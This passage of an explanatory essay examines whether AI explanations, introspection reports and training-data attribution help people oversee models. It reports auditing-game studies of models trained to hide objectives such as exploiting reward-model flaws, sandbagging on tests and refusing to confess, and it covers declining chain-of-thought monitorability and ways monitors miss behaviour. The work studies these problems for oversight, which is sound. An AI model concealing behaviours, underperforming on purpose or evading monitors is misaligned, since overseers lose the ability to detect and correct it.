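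Lederman and Mahowald also found that some reports of detecting an injection come from a tendency to say yes to questions like this one. At one setting with a high detection rate, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. At many other layers, it reported injections into a different model as often as injections into itself. They still conclude that some detection is genuine, because at certain layers Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these false claims.

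Their objection may not apply fully to Claude, which they did not test, but Lindsey's results don't rule it out. Random vectors, which represent no concept, also led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, although they had to be stronger than concept vectors.

Success rates also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while the model processed earlier text, then removed it before asking the model about it. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, but better prompts gave accuracies of up to 84.0%. Post-training seems to matter too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when the model answered as the assistant it had been trained to be.

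An injected concept is present in the model's activations when it answers, whereas the documents that taught it a fact had their effect during training. Even a model that reported its activations perfectly could name those documents only if training had stored some trace of them that became active when the model recalled the fact.

### Training a model to describe a change

Some researchers train models to make such reports instead of hoping that the ability is already there. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, start with a model *M* and a fine-tuned copy of it. The difference between their weights, δ, contains everything that the fine-tuning changed. Goel and colleagues train an adapter *A*, a small set of additional weight changes, so that the fine-tuned copy can answer questions about δ once they add *A* to it. The order of the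 changes makes no difference:

(*M* + δ) + *A* = (*M* + *A*) + δ

The left side is a fine-tuned model that can now describe its own changes. The right side is an interpreter, *M* + *A*, that takes a weight change as input. Researchers can therefore train one adapter on many weight changes and use it on a new one.

A similar approach works on activations. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to report injected concepts. In one trial, it correctly named "volcano", a concept that had not been injected during training. Lederman and Mahowald list other studies that trained models to report internal states, including one by Rivera and Africa (2026).

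These descriptions are easier to check than an ordinary model's account of itself, because researchers can make the change themselves and compare the description with it. They need to use changes that the describer never saw in training, since it could otherwise have memorised the answers.

Even then, a describer can be right by guessing. If most of the changes in its training concerned geography, "it learned about a city" will often correctly describe a new change. The describer can also draw on the background knowledge of the model it is built from. If it is told that a fine-tuned copy has learned the capital of France, it will answer "Paris" without using δ. And because δ is part of the model that answers, the describer may show the new behaviour instead of describing it, as the models trained to prefer risk may have done.

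Invented facts make guessing harder. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents that give Ostrel as the capital of Velmora and another on documents that give Tarn, then ask the describer what each copy learned. The describer would have to use the weights to get both right. Asking it about an unchanged copy would show how often it reports changes when there are none. Neither test would show that the describer can identify sources, since two different sets of documents about Ostrel could produce nearly the same δ. To test that, the researcher would have to fine-tune copies on different documents that state the same facts and check whether the describer can tell the copies apart.

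## Do these explanations help people oversee models?

A user oversees a model by checking one of its answers. An engineer looks for the training data behind an error, an auditor searches for unwanted behaviour that nobody has described yet, and a regulator or publisher tries to hold the developer to account. An explanation can be faithful enough for one of these tasks but not for another.

| Task | Explanation most likely to help | Faithfulness it needs |
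|---|---|---|
| Checking one answer | Evidence the reader can check, such as a source passage | Little, as long as the evidence supports the answer |
| Correcting bad training data | A ranking of influential documents | Enough that changing those documents changes the behaviour |
| Discovering an unwanted behaviour | Anything that suggests where to look | Little for a first lead, which the auditor can test, but much more for a final verdict |
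| Holding a developer to account | Records of the training data, and tests that outsiders can run | A lot, because other people bear the cost of an error |

### Checking one answer

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers, split into five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search system, and some saw a short explanation ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

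| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The explanations saved time and helped on average, but when they were wrong, people did worse than chance. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, so someone who always agreed with it could expect to score slightly higher than the people who read its explanations and decided for themselves. The explanations seem to have helped mainly because the verdicts were usually right, and they did not help people notice the wrong ones.

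Compared with the paragraphs, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong. If those differences stayed the same for other models, people would be more accurate on average with explanations than with paragraphs only if the model was right more than about 70% of the time. A more accurate model would therefore make explanations look better on average, even if people were no better at catching its errors.

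In the other two conditions, people saw either ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim or its explanation together with the paragraphs. Both conditions reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but neither made people more accurate overall than the paragraphs alone did.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers separately varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

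People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. This result is less certain, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added the contradictions themselves. Something else about those three questions could have made people suspicious.

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" for any details that support an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it. Their results are therefore about how people respond to supporting text in general.

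Not every study finds that explanations increase over-reliance. Sun describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues (2026) in which people who saw explanations relied on wrong answers no more than people who saw none. Participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Those who reported relying less on the AI system also reported using the evidence more. The evidence may have made people more careful, or careful people may have been more likely to use it.

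### When the reader cannot check the answer

Many people ask a model about things they can't check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants.

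| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Seeing the chain of thought raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Measured by the difference in the last column, it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided arguments did. These figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell the difference.

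Two-sided arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 7.3 points below the condition with no explanation. But each condition included only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so this gap is about seven judgements and could easily be chance. So could the small rise for one-sided arguments.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases and the chains of thought in 56.5%. However, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered. Participants therefore gave higher ratings to the explanations that were less connected to the process they were supposed to describe, as Jacovi and Goldberg would expect if readers' ratings measure plausibility. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result by Sharma and colleagues (2024), whose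 participants trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine explanations when they saw only one kind at a time.

### What no warning is worth

In tests with planted hints, a chain of thought often left out the hint that changed the answer. How much should a reader worry about an answer whose explanation contains no warning?

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers rest on a bad source, such as a satirical article that the model took seriously. The explanation reveals the bad source in 40% of these cases, and it never names a bad source when there is none. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 rest on a bad source. The explanations reveal 40 of these and miss 60. The other 900 answers are fine and also come without a warning, so 60 of the 960 answers without a warning rest on a bad source:

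60 / 960 = 6.25%

A warning settles the question in this example, but the lack of one lowers the chance of a bad source only from 10% to 6.25%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a bad source before reading the explanation and *r* is the share of bad sources that explanations reveal, the chance after an explanation with no warning is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

Explanations would have to reveal about 91% of bad sources to lower the chance of a bad source from 10% to 1% when there is no warning. Asking for a second explanation would help if its omissions were independent of the first one's. Both explanations would miss 36 of the 100 bad sources, so the chance of a bad source when neither gave a warning would be 36 / 936, or about 3.8%. But a second explanation would add little if the model left out the same things again, which it may well do.

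False alarms mostly make warnings less reliable. If explanations also named a bad source for 5% of the good answers, there would be 45 false warnings and 40 true ones, so only 47% of warnings would be right. The chance of a bad source when there is no warning would hardly change, at about 6.6%.

Developers face the same problem when they use a chain of thought as a safeguard. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another model, can detect a behaviour of concern by reading the chain. A chain can misdescribe much of the model's process and still be monitorable for a particular behaviour if it contains enough information for the observer to notice that behaviour. The rate *r* in the example is a simple measure of monitorability.

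OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Such a fall is hard to notice in ordinary use. If *r* dropped from 70% to 40%, the chance of a bad source after no warning would roughly double, from 3.2% to 6.25%, but the reader would still see an explanation with no warning. A developer that relies on chains of thought therefore needs to measure monitorability again for every new model and have other safeguards for behaviour that does not show up in them.

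Users are in a weaker position than the developer. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the chain of thought rather than the full text. A rate measured on full chains may be too optimistic for summaries, since a summary can omit the one sentence that mattered.

### Correcting bad training data

An engineer who wants to remove an unwanted behaviour can use a list of influential documents even if many of them are harmless. Deleting a few thousand harmless documents from a large dataset usually does little harm. Missing the documents that cause the behaviour is worse, because the behaviour will remain.

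*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a real fault in OLMo 2. In the last part of its training, the model had learned from pairs of responses, one labelled as better than the other. The pairs had accidentally taught it to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a distractor. The researchers used the model's activations to group its behaviours, found this one among the groups and ranked the training pairs by their contribution to it. They then changed the data and trained again:

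| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Remove the identified pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove everything written by the models that had produced the problem pairs | 85% |

The retraining is better evidence than the ranking, because the behaviour became less common after the pairs were removed. But more than a third of it remained, so either the ranking missed some of the responsible pairs or the model learned part of the behaviour from something else.

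The third change worked best and needed the least precise attribution. Once the engineers knew which models had written the bad responses, they did not have to decide which individual pairs were responsible. Swapping labels on a larger scale slightly reduced the model's other abilities, while removing pairs did not reduce any of the abilities the researchers tested.

These results concern a behaviour that came from a relatively small dataset at the end of training. A false fact from pretraining is harder to correct because attribution methods often rank the sentences that state a fact below other text, and retraining takes so much computation. Outsiders usually can't try attribution or retraining because they don't have the training data. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of nearly 70 studies, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) describe this lack of access as an obstacle to any use of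 training data attribution for commercial models.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Finding a behaviour that nobody has noticed is harder. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret objective or habit and another group tries to discover it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and gave it to four teams. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed. The training data also included documents that described the flaws, which a team could find with the right search terms. Such documents wouldn't exist for a behaviour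 that arose by accident, so searching the data would normally be harder.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether a team of auditors could identify which of ten models were hiding their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. Prompting alone was not enough. Several internal tools looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming, and they warn that this success is not strong evidence that the tools would have worked during the audit. Because a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer, the study could not estimate how often any method succeeds.

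In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat the audit as many times as researchers like. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour to some models through documents that describe it and to others through conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in total.

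The auditor could always chat with the model and, except in the chat-only runs, had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses about the hidden behaviour was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all got the model to write outside its usual role and used another model to generate a wide range of prompts. The best tool, at 58.0%, had the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't write any. It never used the raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it in this form.

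Internal tools helped with only some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

One model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into interpretable features. The autoencoder helped because the auditor used features for AI governance to decide what to ask about. The auditor failed to discover that another model was cheating on programming tests, although the same tool had found features for the format of programming problems. The auditor asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating.

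Internal tools can also mislead an auditor. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered the models towards honesty by changing their activations, the success rate fell to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating them.

The success rates are based on lenient scoring, in which an auditor succeeds if any one of ten guesses is right. That suits an early search for leads but not a final report, in which every false accusation matters. The rates may also understate the usefulness of internal tools, since a person or a more capable model might make better use of what the tools find.

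If a model explained its own behaviour faithfully, an auditor might not need internal tools. *Pando* (2026) tested this with 720 small models, each trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models explained their decisions faithfully, some gave false explanations and some gave none. When the explanations were faithful, prompting alone predicted the model's decisions at least as well as every internal tool. In a real audit, however, nobody knows in advance whether a model's explanations are faithful. The same problem affects models trained to describe their own weight changes, so an auditor needs to check their reports before relying on them.

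### Do planted behaviours resemble real ones?

All these audits depend on the planted model being a good substitute for a real one. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that many planted models are not, because researchers train them only to show the target behaviour and don't check what else the training does. One Pando model had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no" and gave no explanation when asked. Training had damaged its ability to hold a conversation, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude that it was concealing its reasons.

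Wang and colleagues trained new versions of 80 of the Pando models, using the same hidden rules but a gentler method. The new versions were closer to the original model in general knowledge, conversation and reasoning style. The logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the model into word predictions, improved most at recovering the rule where general knowledge and conversation improved most. Among 19 models from another collection, those with better general knowledge were also easier to read with the logit lens (correlation 0.76).

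These are correlations, and the training methods differed in more than the damage they did. Still, they are a reason to doubt rankings of auditing tools based on a single set of planted models. The error can also go the other way, because narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces in a model's activations. These traces would make internal tools look better than they would on a model that picked up the same behaviour gradually.

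### Holding a developer to account

An outsider who suspects a developer of using data it promised not to use needs more evidence than the developer's or the model's explanation. Many companies, for example, say they don't train on business customers' conversations about supplied documents. The usual tests of such claims look for text the model has memorised. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) points out that these tests don't suit reinforcement learning, where a conversation affects the model only indirectly, by changing which responses the training process rewards.

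The proposed alternative borrows a technique from attacks on training data. The auditor supplies conversations that would train the model to respond to a particular trigger in a recognisable way, then checks whether the released model does so. The auditor doesn't need access to the developer's data or the model's weights. The test can show that some of the planted conversations influenced the model, but not which other customers' data the developer used. If the model doesn't respond to the trigger as expected, the developer may have left the conversations out of training, or their effect may have been too weak to detect.

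Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to publish their summaries. The Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since August 2, 2026.

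The summary describes the training data as a whole. It could help a newspaper find out whether a developer collected a lot of text from its website, but it doesn't list every document or describe what the model learned from any of them. A developer can fully meet the requirement without being able to trace any of the model's answers to its training data.

The act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The organisation has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to explain the model's internal mechanism or the training documents behind its output. A bank could comply by explaining that the system produced a credit score,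 that the score was too low and that missed payments were the main factor, if this was true.

This right was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028, for others. The right depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before those duties apply.

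### When an explanation names the wrong cause

An explanation that names the wrong training document can do more harm than no explanation, because someone may act on it. Suppose a model falsely states that a surgeon lost her licence, and a search of the training data finds a newspaper article with almost the same words. The surgeon might blame the newspaper. But the article may have quoted the rumour to deny it, or the model may have learned the claim from a forum that worded it differently. The model may even have combined details about two surgeons with similar names, in which case no document contains the false claim and the newspaper did nothing wrong. Each possibility calls for a different correction.

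Sindlinger and colleagues list compensation for the owners of training data among the uses of attribution, but even with an accurate method, people have to choose what to measure. In the earlier example, ten documents together taught a model the capital of Velmora, and removing any one of them left the answer unchanged. The owners would receive nothing if they were paid for each document's effect on the answer, but a tenth each if payment were based on log probability. Neither result is a mistake about the model, so the parties would have to agree on a measure before anyone calculated the payments.

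Errors in the scores would add to the problem. A scheme that used the scores tested by Sindlinger and colleagues would sometimes pay for fragments containing little more than a name and a date, and underpay the people who wrote the sentences that state the facts. Once publishers knew how the scores worked, they would have a reason to produce more of these fragments.

Removing the wrong data can appear to solve a problem without solving it. A developer asked to delete private information may remove the ten documents that an attribution method ranks highest, then retrain the model. If the original model learned the information from other pages, the retrained one can still reveal it, and the ten deleted documents may have taught something useful. The developer can catch this error by asking the retrained model about the information in several wordings. A publisher underpaid or a newspaper blamed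 because of a wrong attribution usually can't run a comparable test, because only the developer has the training data.
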